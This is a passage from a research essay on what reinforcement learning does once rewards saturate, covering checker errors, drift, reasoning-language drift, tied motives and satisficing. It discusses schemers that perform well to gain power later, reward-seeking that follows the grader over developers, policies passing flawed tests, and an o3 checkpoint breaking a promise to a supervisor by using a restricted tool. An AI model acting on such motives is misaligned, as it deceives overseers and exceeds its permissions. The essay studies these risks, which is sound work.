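Clipping can't explain all of these gains, because some occurred in an earlier set of 55 runs in which no token went beyond the clipping limits. Formatting may explain part of them, since all 15 runs that ended at 50% or more fell below that level when the grader required the answer on a separate line in the requested form. The random-reward runs also included a term intended as a KL penalty. Its gradient need not average to zero when the trainer samples only from the most likely tokens, as it did here, so the random rewards may not have been the only influence.

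Unbiased noise can also shift average behavior without clipping. If *f* is a smooth measure of behavior and the random gradient ĝ has mean zero and covariance C, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta+\eta\hat g)-f(\theta)] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\nabla^2 f\;C\big)$$

For example, suppose a policy with one logit chooses an option 90% of the time, and noise moves the logit up or down by 0.1 with equal chance. The probability becomes either 90.86% or 89.06%, which average 89.96%. The average probability falls slightly because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%. With Adam, even the average change in the logit can be nonzero, because the optimizer rescales each gradient according to earlier ones.

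Training with random rewards can cause large changes unrelated to correctness, and the result depends on the starting model and the seed. But most groups in these runs had nonzero advantages, and many runs started with low accuracy, so a policy near the maximum reward should drift much more slowly.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Checker errors can keep advantages nonzero after real failures have gone. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. As the policy improves, these errors make up a growing share of the failures that the trainer sees:

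| True failure rate | Share of apparent failures that are checker errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

Even a perfect policy would then appear to fail 1% of the time, and 7.7% of its groups of eight would contain an apparent failure. Training on such a group typically penalizes one correct answer and reinforces the other seven, so updates never stop entirely.

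Rad and colleagues summarize a checker's quality as

$$J = 1-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}-\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$$

where δ_FN is the share of correct answers it rejects and δ_FP the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, training still removes real failures. If J is zero, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the policy only drifts. If J is negative, training favors wrong answers. The researchers added errors to the test results used to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell according to the sign of J.

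False rejections also slow the last stage of learning. In very large groups, the true failure rate eventually follows

$$q(t)\approx\frac{\sqrt{\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}(1-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}})}}{\eta\,J\,t}$$

whereas with a perfect checker it would fall as 1/t². The difference arises because the rewards keep a nonzero standard deviation, so standardization no longer enlarges the signal from the few real failures. With small groups the failure rate falls only as 1/t even without errors, as the single-logit model showed.

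What these errors do to the choice among correct answers depends on whether they are random. Consider two correct answers, each with a probability of one half, in the softmax model with groups of eight and standardization. If the checker rejects each answer 1% of the time, the errors favor neither on average, but the log-odds between them wander by about

$$0.1\,\eta\sqrt{T}$$

over T updates. At a learning rate of 0.1, 10,000 updates would typically turn an even split into one of about 73 to 27, with chance deciding which answer leads. Rad and colleagues compare this sampling noise to genetic drift, in which the frequencies of equally fit genes change by chance in a finite population. The wandering slows when one answer becomes rare, because the trainer then seldom samples it.

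If the checker rejects the first answer 1% of the time and never rejects the second, the two no longer earn the same average reward. The policy then reaches the same 73-to-27 split in about 800 updates, always in favor of the second answer. Such an error could come from a checking program that can't read fractions, or from a time limit that occasionally stops slow but correct code. The resulting policy favors decimals or short programs because the checker rewarded them more reliably, though the preference may look arbitrary.

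A wrong answer that the checker always accepts is harder to notice. It earns 1 every time, the same as a correct answer, so the reward does not train the policy to avoid it. J is an average, so it can be close to 1 even if the checker makes one such error.

### Noise and drift at zero loss

Supervised learning has a well-studied form of drift among equally good solutions. A large network can often fit its training data perfectly with many settings of its weights, and these settings form a connected set with zero loss. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analyzes how stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a few examples, moves along such a set.

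A loss with two weights illustrates the mechanism:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,h(y)\,x^2$$

The points with x = 0 all have zero loss and form the floor of a valley. The positive function h(y) determines how steep the valley's walls are at each y. Suppose noise keeps moving x around zero with variance s², with no preference for either direction. The gradient in the y direction is then ½h′(y)s² on average, so descent steadily moves y toward places where h is smaller and the valley is wider.

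In the general case, Li and colleagues consider training in which random errors keep disturbing the labels. The network then drifts toward *flatter* solutions, which have a smaller sum of curvatures. The speed of this drift is proportional to η², the square of the learning rate, so it takes on the order of 1/η² steps to have a substantial effect, or about 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The drift can reduce the number of examples needed for training. In one type of linear model with *d* inputs, of which only κ matter, SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln *d*, while ordinary gradient descent from certain starting points needs at least on the order of *d*.

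This drift requires noise that persists at zero loss. Their equation for the movement along the valley is

$$dY=\partial\Phi(Y)\,\sigma(Y)\,dW+\tfrac12\,\partial^2\Phi(Y)[\Sigma(Y)]\,dt$$

Here Φ maps each point to the place on the floor that gradient descent without noise would reach from it, σ describes the gradient noise, Σ = σσᵀ is its covariance, and W is a random walk in continuous time. If the noise is zero on the floor, both terms are zero and the network stays where it is. This happens with squared error and clean labels, because a network that fits every example exactly has zero gradient on whichever examples the trainer samples.

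The same happens in reinforcement learning when every rollout in a group earns the same reward. The group's gradient is exactly zero, so sampling different rollouts creates no noise. Checker errors keep the updates going, as label noise does, but label noise at zero loss pushes the network only at right angles to the set of zero-loss solutions. A checker error can reward one correct answer and penalize another, which moves the policy in a random direction along the set of policies that tie for the maximum reward.

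The theorem also assumes that the weights can reach the minimum of the loss. A softmax policy approaches perfect success only as its logits grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Noise might still favor policies whose success survives small changes to the weights, since fragile ones would fail more often and training would correct them. This is a reasonable guess, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

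### Language drift in reasoning text

Language models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes write reasoning that people find hard to read, with odd phrases, mixed languages or words used in unusual senses. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), Sullivan and Koller argue that rewards for the final answer do not constrain the reasoning text, so it can drift without limit.

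The first part of this claim is too strong while some answers still fail. The reasoning receives the same advantage as the final answer, so ways of writing that correlate with success become more common, like the checking habit in the earlier example. Once every answer succeeds, the claim becomes accurate because the reward no longer distinguishes between ways of writing, but the reward also stops changing the text.

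Their first theorem measures language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where P_human is an ideal distribution of human reasoning and answers. It considers every sequence of policies in which the expected reward never falls from one policy to the next, and shows that the final policy can be arbitrarily far from P_human. The proof relies on the freedom to change the reasoning while keeping the answers right.

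The theorem concerns what the reward permits, not what training is likely to do. It includes sequences that no gradient method would follow, and Sullivan and Koller say that this kind of training allows drift but doesn't in itself cause it. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

The measure also captures differences other than strange language. Like any forward KL divergence, it becomes large whenever the policy rarely produces something that the reference, here a person, might write. For example, a model that always produced the same well-written English proof would have a very high score.

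This matters even more for another of their theorems, which states that any limit on drift also limits the highest possible reward. People sometimes give wrong answers, but a policy must stop giving them to reach the maximum. By this measure, the policy therefore moves infinitely far from human language, even if its reasoning stays readable. The researchers acknowledge that the change may lie entirely in the answers, but they argue that if the same reasoning came with different answers, its meaning would have shifted. That may be true of problems that people can't solve, but it doesn't show that readable reasoning lowers accuracy in general.

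Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small base models on grade-school math, running reinforcement learning five times on each model and supervised training on worked solutions another five times. They then gave other models part of the trained models' reasoning, without the question, and checked how often those other models could guess the final answer. Reasoning from the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

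Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn more. Each Llama or Gemma run's reasoning was also harder for other runs of the same model to follow than reasoning from supervised runs, which suggests that each run developed its own habits.

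The test can't separate unusual language from poor reasoning, since a final answer that doesn't follow from the earlier steps is also hard to guess. None of the models had saturated. Average accuracy after reinforcement learning was 23% for Llama, 12% for Gemma and 79% for Qwen. The trainer used DAPO, which discards groups whose responses all earn the same reward, so only groups with differing rewards changed the models. The experiments therefore concern habits that develop while a model is still learning the task.

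Some strange text may even help the model succeed. One cited study found that accuracy fell considerably when researchers removed the illegible parts of a model's reasoning. If those parts did help, keeping them earned more reward, so they weren't drift in the sense of change that isn't driven by differences in reward. The gibberish in the sail-problem run is a better example of change after saturation, although the entropy bonus probably helped produce it.

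## Motives and unseen situations that the reward leaves open

Tied policies can also differ in ways that, unlike strange reasoning text, no training episode reveals. Suppose the coin agent's screen shows a counter that, during training, always matches the number of coins collected. One policy collects coins until it has ten, while another does whatever makes the counter read ten. They play identically throughout training, but in a new level with a switch that sets the counter to ten, the second policy flips the switch and leaves the coins alone.

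A *motive*, as the term is used here, is what a policy pursues when things that always went together in training come apart. It doesn't have to involve feelings or explicit plans. The ties discussed so far suggest an argument about motives:

1. Policies with different motives can earn the same maximal reward in training.
2. When rewards are equal, the reward produces no update that favors one motive over another.
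3. The starting model, the inductive bias and the path taken before saturation therefore decide which motive the policy has, and saturation leaves it in place.

This tie can be closer than the one between the stopper and the collector. Those two produce different episodes, so an entropy bonus, a KL penalty or a small penalty per move can favor one of them. Two policies that assign the same probabilities to every output on every training prompt have the same entropy, divergence from the reference and secondary rewards, so none of these terms can favor either one. Training on new prompts may still change the two policies in different ways because their weights differ.

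### Three families of motive

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*, which treats a policy's decisions as the work of many patterns of computation that gain or lose influence during training. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up by Mallen, describes three families of motive that all do about as well as possible under this selection:

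- *Fitness-seekers* pursue influence over the system's later behavior, or something that leads closely to it. The best-known kind is the *reward-seeker*, which aims for high reward on the current episode.
- *Schemers* have some long-term goal and perform well in training because that helps them gain influence they can use later.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives, such as passing test cases and pleasing the user, that add up to high reward on the training tasks.

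After training, a schemer might try to take power, while a kludge might behave much as it did before or fail in some odd way. Because the families are about equally fit, Mallen concludes that what emerges depends on "implicit priors", a catch-all term for influences other than selection by behavior. These influences are roughly the same as the starting model and inductive bias in the argument above.

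Ties also occur within a family. Reward-seekers care about the whole episode, but a policy could instead care only about the *return* on its current action, which is the sum of later rewards, each discounted by a factor γ per step:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Language models are usually trained with a single reward at the end of the episode and γ = 1. Every action's return then equals the episode's reward, so the two motives lead to the same behavior. They can lead to different behavior when rewards arrive at different times and γ is lower. If γ is 0.5, an action that earns 1 immediately has a return of 1, while an action that earns 1.5 a step later has a return of 0.75. The return-seeker therefore takes the immediate reward, and the reward-seeker takes the larger one.

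Alex Turner disputes the assumption that training on reward tends to produce a policy that seeks reward. In Turner's view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations may have had nothing to do with reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen routines for recognizing and picking up trash. If the robot later learns about the button, it may have no inclination to press it, because it has never acted in order to get the button pressed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) likewise calls a policy reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior.

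Critics reply that enough training should produce a policy that acts for the sake of reward, because such a policy earns more whenever the highest-reward action isn't the one that best does the task. This can happen only if the policy at least occasionally tries the higher-reward action in such a situation. A robot that could earn reward by pressing a button, for example, gets no update from that reward if it never presses the button. If the highest-reward action is always the one that best does the task in training, the reward gives no grounds for either expecting or ruling out a reward-seeker.

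### Small differences in reliability and speed

Different motives may not earn exactly the same reward. Suppose two motives start with equal influence, each has its own logit in a softmax, and one succeeds on an extra 0.1% of attempts. With exact gradients, no standardization and a learning rate of 1, the more successful motive needs about 6,600 updates to reach 90% of the influence and about 54,000 to reach 99%. With a 5% gap, those numbers fall to about 130 and 1,100. A very small difference in reliability could therefore determine which motive dominates by the end of a long run, while having almost no effect in a short one.

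Scheming may reduce a model's reward somewhat because it takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its long-term goal and watch for chances to act on that goal directly. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) is a report on whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of extra reasoning outweighs any advantage schemers have from simpler goals. The size of this disadvantage depends on the reward. If the model writes its reasoning out and the trainer rewards brevity, standardizing the rewards can turn a few extra tokens into a full-sized penalty once every answer is correct. If the reasoning takes place inside the network and adds no tokens, a length reward doesn't penalize it.

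Mallen suggests that a schemer might lose the part that checks whether good behavior still serves its goals, because training never requires that check, and so become a fitness-seeker. Training on other prompts would have to overwrite the weights involved, because prompts where the policy already earns the maximum reward give no reward gradient and weight decay is far too slow.

The reward also doesn't keep a schemer's goal from changing, because a schemer that wants paperclips behaves the same way in training as one that wants staples. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that such a goal might "float around" as training continues. That would undermine the usual reason for scheming, which is to preserve the goal.

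A flawed grader is the most troubling way for a tie between motives to break. Suppose a coding model is meant to write correct programs, but a few of the tests reject correct code. A policy that aims for correctness fails those tests and earns less than the maximum reward, so training favors a policy that aims to pass whatever the tests check.

### What more training tasks can separate

Adding training tasks can separate policies that earn the same reward on a single task. For example, some new levels could have a switch that sets the coin agent's counter to ten while the reward still depends on the coins collected. The policy that relies on the counter would fail there. In a similar example from Carlsmith, an agent trained to get gold coins never encounters any other gold object, so it would earn the same reward whether its drive was for gold coins or for gold in general.

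However, training on new tasks doesn't always replace the motive. The counter-watching policy could learn to ignore the counter only when it sees a switch. It would then earn the maximum reward on the enlarged set of levels but still go wrong if something other than a switch changed the counter.

It is unclear whether training on many tasks produces one general motive or many narrow drives. The behavioral selection model includes an argument for the general motive. When a policy meets a new kind of task, its narrow drives may not help, but it may still know what would earn reward. Each such task strengthens the general motive. But developers might use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow drive for each kind would be enough.

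Extra tasks are least useful against reward-seeking. A competent reward-seeker adapts to whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues point out that it can therefore score as well as an aligned policy on every task that developers add. Mallen discusses *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in a closed environment. A pure reward-seeker would accept if it believed the offer. A policy that wanted to be deployed would decline, because accepting might lead developers not to deploy it. If developers then trained against every model that accepted, they might end up with a policy that wants to be deployed, or with a schemer, because both pass the test.

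### Why counting motives settles little

When several motives would earn equally high reward, one way to predict which one training will produce is to count the motives of each kind. Carlsmith examines an argument of this type. A policy that pursues the intended goal needs one fairly specific goal, and so does a reward-seeker, but almost any ambitious long-term goal could lead to scheming. On this argument, far more of the motives that earn high reward belong to schemers, so training should probably produce a schemer.

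This conclusion holds if training is equally likely to arrive at each motive, which nobody has shown. Suppose that 99 of 100 maximum-reward motives are forms of scheming. If all 100 were equally likely, training would produce a schemer 99% of the time. If training were 1,000 times as likely to produce the one other motive as any particular form of scheming, the figure would be 9%. Carlsmith compares this to using the numbers of Chinese, Mexican and Thai restaurants nearby to guess where someone will eat. If the person strongly prefers one cuisine, the counts are little help in predicting the choice.

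Carlsmith therefore rejects the strict version of the counting argument but still gives some weight to the large number of goals that would lead a model to scheme. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation and was trained with ordinary methods.

Carlsmith also considers a version of the argument that follows the path of training. If a policy's current motive falls short of the maximum reward, gradient descent may move to the nearest motive that reaches it, and scheming goals are so common that one of them may be nearest. But gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to increase reward, and it's not clear that a slightly longer-term goal would earn slightly more. Earlier training has also already pointed the policy toward something close to the intended goal. And once the policy earns the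 maximum reward, the reward no longer pushes it toward another motive, even if a simpler or more common one is nearby.

### Preferences in mazes that training never included

Counting does not show which motives networks tend to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by training 108 small agents to navigate mazes from images. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and most then went through a second stage of training with a different goal object. During training, the goal was the only object in the maze. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

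No reward had ever compared two objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically. Their choices were in fact fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent, and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Guessing would give about 50%.

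Shape usually mattered more than color in the agents' preferences, as earlier work on image networks had found. Agents learned to prefer the cross most readily and black least readily. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that weren't part of the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and the second goal's new feature less, so reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences.

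These results support the third step of the argument, since inductive bias and training order shaped choices that the reward left open. Such choices can also be predictable. A model with a few variables, adjusted by gradient ascent on each stage's goal, predicted the preferences well, even for types of training it hadn't been fitted to. But the experiment used only one agent per sequence of goals, so it doesn't measure how much the outcome depends on the random seed.

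### Unseen starting states in a linear system

In one simple setting, it is possible to calculate what a policy will do in situations it never trained on. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, consider a system whose state x is a list of D numbers. At each step,

$$x_{h+1}=Ax_h+Bu_h,\qquad u_h=Kx_h$$

where A and B describe the system and the matrix K is the controller that training adjusts. The cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states over H steps, so the best controller brings the state to zero immediately. If the training runs start from too few states to span all D dimensions, infinitely many controllers reach the minimum cost. They all act the same way from the training states and can differ in any way elsewhere.

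Training starts at K = 0, and each update changes K only along directions that the system has visited. Razin and colleagues prove that the controller therefore does nothing in any direction at right angles to every visited state. It can handle new starting states only if the system passed through similar ones during training.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional system runs for two steps, B is the identity matrix, and every training run starts at (1, 0). If A leaves the state unchanged, the system never leaves the first axis, and the controller learns nothing about (0, 1). If A swaps the state's two numbers, the untrained system moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back. After one update with a learning rate of 1/4, the controller brings (1, 0) to zero. It also halves the state that follows (0, 1), from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), even though no training run started at (0, 1).

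The training cost is now at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so the half-learned response to (0, 1) stops changing. With very small updates, training reaches the same minimum cost, but (0, 1) leads to about (0.75, 0) instead. The learning rate alone changes how the trained controller behaves from an unseen start.

For larger systems that cycle through all D directions, Razin and colleagues prove that the error from unseen starts is at most

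$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

of the error of a controller that solves the training starts and ignores every other direction. With five dimensions, the bound is 64% for runs of five steps and 2.6% for runs of 45, because longer runs visit the other directions more often before the controller has learned to stop them.

The guarantee for randomly chosen systems is much weaker. It covers only the first update and requires a tiny learning rate. With five dimensions and two steps, the guaranteed average improvement is about 0.01%. But in simulations with five steps, fully trained controllers did substantially better on unseen starts than controllers that ignored those starts.

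This inductive bias also differs from the one in linear regression, where gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. Here, the controller with the smallest weights does nothing in the untrained directions, but in the cycling system training finds a better controller.

Razin and colleagues saw a similar effect with neural networks that controlled a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadcopter. Early in training both systems fell, which exposed the networks to lower positions. After training, the networks controlled the systems almost perfectly from lower positions that had never been starting positions in training. Other networks did equally well from the training starting positions but failed from the lower ones. All of these experiments computed exact gradients through a known system rather than estimating them from the rewards of sampled attempts.

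If the same holds for the coin agent, its behavior near a busy road may depend on how often it strayed into traffic before it learned to collect ten coins, since those mistakes gave it some training on roads. An agent that mastered the level quickly may have had no such training, and the reward won't provide any once the agent reliably earns the maximum.

### Alice and Bob

Language models can also carry behavior over to situations where the reward didn't apply. Barzdukas and colleagues built an example with Gemma 3 1B, a small model. They gave it the same multiple-choice science questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B".

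Supervised training first taught the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name, which makes the active policy easy to identify. The 1,500 training examples were split evenly between the two characters, and the model learned to choose each name about half the time.

The researchers then used GRPO on questions labeled A, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Across five random seeds, average accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. On label B it fell from 0.40 to zero. The model now almost always answered as Alice, who refuses questions labeled B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

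The pattern held in several variations:

| Variation | Accuracy on the trained questions | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two different question sets, no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| English or Chinese reasoning instead of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the last variation, the reward depended only on the final answer to questions labeled B. The policy that gave correct answers to those questions reasoned in Chinese. After training, the model also reasoned in Chinese on 95% of questions labeled A, up from 40%.

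These experiments support only part of the argument about tied motives. Alice and Bob were not tied on label A, because Bob refused and earned nothing, and the reward was not saturated at an accuracy of 0.63. The researchers had also built in both policies, along with the link between answering under one label and refusing under the other. A policy that answered under both labels would have tied with Alice, but the supervised examples didn't include one. The result shows that rewarding answers to one set of questions can select several linked behaviors together, including some that the reward didn't measure.

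A related experiment did include a tie. Each question was labeled with a year, and the model had learned three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The 2025 and 2026 policies tied on questions marked 2025 because both answered them. As described earlier, training on those questions mostly selected the 2025 policy, which had been more common at the start. Because that policy refuses questions marked 2026, the tie affected how the model treated the next year's questions. A second round of training, on 2026, raised the share of the 2026 policy to 96%, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero because none of the three policies answers those questions.

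### Do models come to follow their grader?

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in a large model that nobody had deliberately given that motive. They tested checkpoints from an o3 training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

A policy that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave the same way as long as the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree, by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewards one style of code and another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. In a summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the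 *grader gap* for a style *f* as

$$\text{gap}=\operatorname{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f)-\operatorname{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where the other party always wants what the grader doesn't. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. Comparing two copies guards against the possibility that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap grew from early to late checkpoints, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The researchers also applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. This is how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

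| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. An open model trained to exploit flaws in its tests had an average gap of 86 percentage points for one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained three models to favor the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and a test on short programs correctly identified which party each model favored.

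The o3 results are evidence that training pushed the model in a systematic direction, though they come from a single run. They don't show that inductive bias determined which of several equally rewarded motives the model learned. Højmark and colleagues expect training to favor attention to the grader because it scores well across many environments, which is an explanation based on a difference in reward. A model that works out what its grader checks would earn more wherever the grading is imperfect or the instructions are vague. If that is the cause, the pressure should fade as the policy nears the maximum reward, and the policy would keep whatever tendency to follow its grader it had acquired by then.

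## Satisficing, indifference and arbitrariness told apart

When a policy collects ten coins and then stands still, people often call it satisficing because it seems to stop once it has enough. But the word has several technical meanings, which imply different behavior after the tenth coin.

### A search that stops

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in 1955 to describe how people choose when they can't examine every option. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he defines it as a kind of search. The decision maker forms an idea of how good an option to look for, called an *aspiration level*, and takes the first option that meets it.

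Simon's original model of satisficing scores outcomes much as a binary reward does, with 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. If offers arrive one at a time, the seller accepts the first one above that level, so the outcome depends on the order of the offers. A buyer who offers $16,000 on Monday gets the house, even if another would have offered $25,000 on Tuesday.

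If several satisfactory offers arrive on the same day, the seller takes the highest. Simon's satisficer still values money beyond the aspiration level, but doesn't keep searching for more.

An aspiration level can come from maximizing. Simon shows that the lowest price a seller should accept on a given day is the amount they can expect by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, all prices between $10,000 and $20,000 are equally likely, and the seller must sell by the third day. The expected price on the third day is $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. On the first day, the seller can therefore expect $16,250 by waiting, which is the lowest price worth accepting that day. A satisficer with the same two aspiration levels would behave identically, so we can't tell whether an agent is satisficing or maximizing from when it stops alone.

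Simon adds that aspirations tend to rise when good alternatives are easy to find. A person who easily collected ten coins every day might start aiming for fifteen. A cap on a training reward, by contrast, stays where the designer set it.

### A random choice above a threshold

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli use a definition that involves no search. Their satisficer picks at random, with equal probability, among all options whose expected utility is at least *t*. The probability that its choice falls in some subset X of the options C is

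$$P(X)=\frac{\big|\{c\in X:\ u(c)\ge t\}\big|}{\big|\{c\in C:\ u(c)\ge t\}\big|}$$

If this agent has a threshold of ten coins and chooses between a pile of ten and a pile of twelve, it takes each pile half the time, whereas Simon's seller would take the twelve.

Choosing at random favors the most numerous kind of option. Suppose one path leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of two. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3. In two of the six orders, the satisficer always takes the path with two outcomes. In the other four, it is equally likely to take either path, so it never favors the path with one outcome.

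Turner and Tadepalli prove a version of this for many decision rules, including maximizing and satisficing. They conclude that satisficers, like maximizers, tend to choose actions that keep more outcomes available, such as staying alive in Pac-Man. Settling for any sufficient option therefore doesn't guarantee modest behavior.

### Sampling from the better part of a distribution

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* also chooses at random among good options, but it weights them by a *base distribution*, such as how likely a person is to take each action. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10% of that distribution. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, presents this as a way to formalize satisficing.

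Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an exact definition. Sort the actions from worst to best by utility, and let D be the base distribution. For a chosen fraction *q*, find the action *a\** at which the best part begins. The quantilizer then chooses action *a* with probability

$$Q_q(a)=\begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above } a^*\\[2pt] 1-\sum_{b \text{ above } a^*} D(b)/q & \text{if } a=a^*\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below } a^*\end{cases}$$

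A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution D. So if actions can do hidden harm, and that harm is never negative, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times the expected harm from D.

Suppose the reward is binary and the base distribution succeeds 30% of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer must include some failures, so it succeeds 60% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer always succeeds, but it uses only a third of the base distribution's successes, and the definition doesn't determine which third because they all have the same reward. Turner and Tadepalli resolve such ties in proportion to the base distribution. The 0.1-quantilizer is then the base distribution conditioned on success, which the optimal policy under a KL penalty also approaches as the penalty weakens.

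Carey, following Taylor, allows tied actions to be ranked in any order. If stoppers make up 3% of the base distribution and collectors 27%, a 0.03-quantilizer could then sample only stoppers or only collectors, depending on that order.

A common objection to satisficing is that an agent might meet its threshold by building a maximizer. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution makes such a plan very unlikely. But this protection weakens when the agent makes many separate choices. Over ten choices with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

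### Indifference between sufficient options

An agent is *indifferent* between two options if it values them equally. An agent whose utility is the number of coins it has, capped at ten, is indifferent between ten coins and twelve. Its utility therefore doesn't predict whether it will stop, keep collecting or wander after the tenth coin.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. By this definition, a stopper that always stops and a collector that always continues have opposite preferences, although both earn the same reward.

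An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, adding a small bonus to one option should make it choose that one. An agent with *incomplete* preferences may keep choosing at random despite the bonus, because it has no common scale on which to compare the options.

Arbitrariness depends on how a preference came about. Suppose half of all random seeds produce agents that always stop and the other half produce agents that always collect. Each agent's behavior shows a firm preference, but the reward explains neither preference. Arbitrary behavior can also be predictable, for example if the policy keeps a behavior from its starting model.

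### From "no reward for more" to "no desire for more"

A capped reward doesn't imply that the trained agent wants no more than the cap. If the reward stops increasing at ten coins, training doesn't reinforce taking an eleventh, but it doesn't discourage it either. An agent that already tends to take extra coins can therefore keep doing so.

The mistake comes from attributing a feature of the training process to the policy it produces. Training changes the policy repeatedly, then almost stops once the policy earns the maximum reward. This resembles Simon's search, in which the order of the alternatives determines which one the searcher accepts. But the first satisfactory house a buyer finds may still have ten bedrooms, and the first satisfactory policy that training reaches may likewise hoard coins.

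The best reply is that a drive has no reason to arise if nothing reinforces it. Most conceivable drives are absent from most trained agents, and we wouldn't expect the coin agent to hoard pebbles just because the reward allows it. The reply is strong for drives that, like pebble hoarding, have no connection to earning the reward.

It is much weaker for drives that existed before training or helped the agent reach the cap. A language model learns from text in which many people want more money than they need, and a game agent may have trained earlier on an uncapped score. Even an agent that started with no interest in coins has to learn to collect the first ten.

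For example, suppose the agent passes twelve coins in every episode and picks up each one with the same probability. If that probability is 90%, it gets at least ten coins in 89% of episodes. To get ten in 99.9% of episodes, it has to pick up about 98% of the coins it passes. Training strengthens the habit of picking up coins because it helps the agent reach ten, but the habit applies equally to the eleventh and twelfth coins. A stopper needs the same habit and must also learn to stop at ten, which earns no extra reward. We should therefore expect a collector here unless something else favors stopping.

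The opposite inference is also unsafe. A collector may pick up nearby coins out of habit but be unwilling to cross a busy road for one. The cap still helps, because without it training would keep reinforcing agents that found ways to collect more.

### What each influence does to the coin agent

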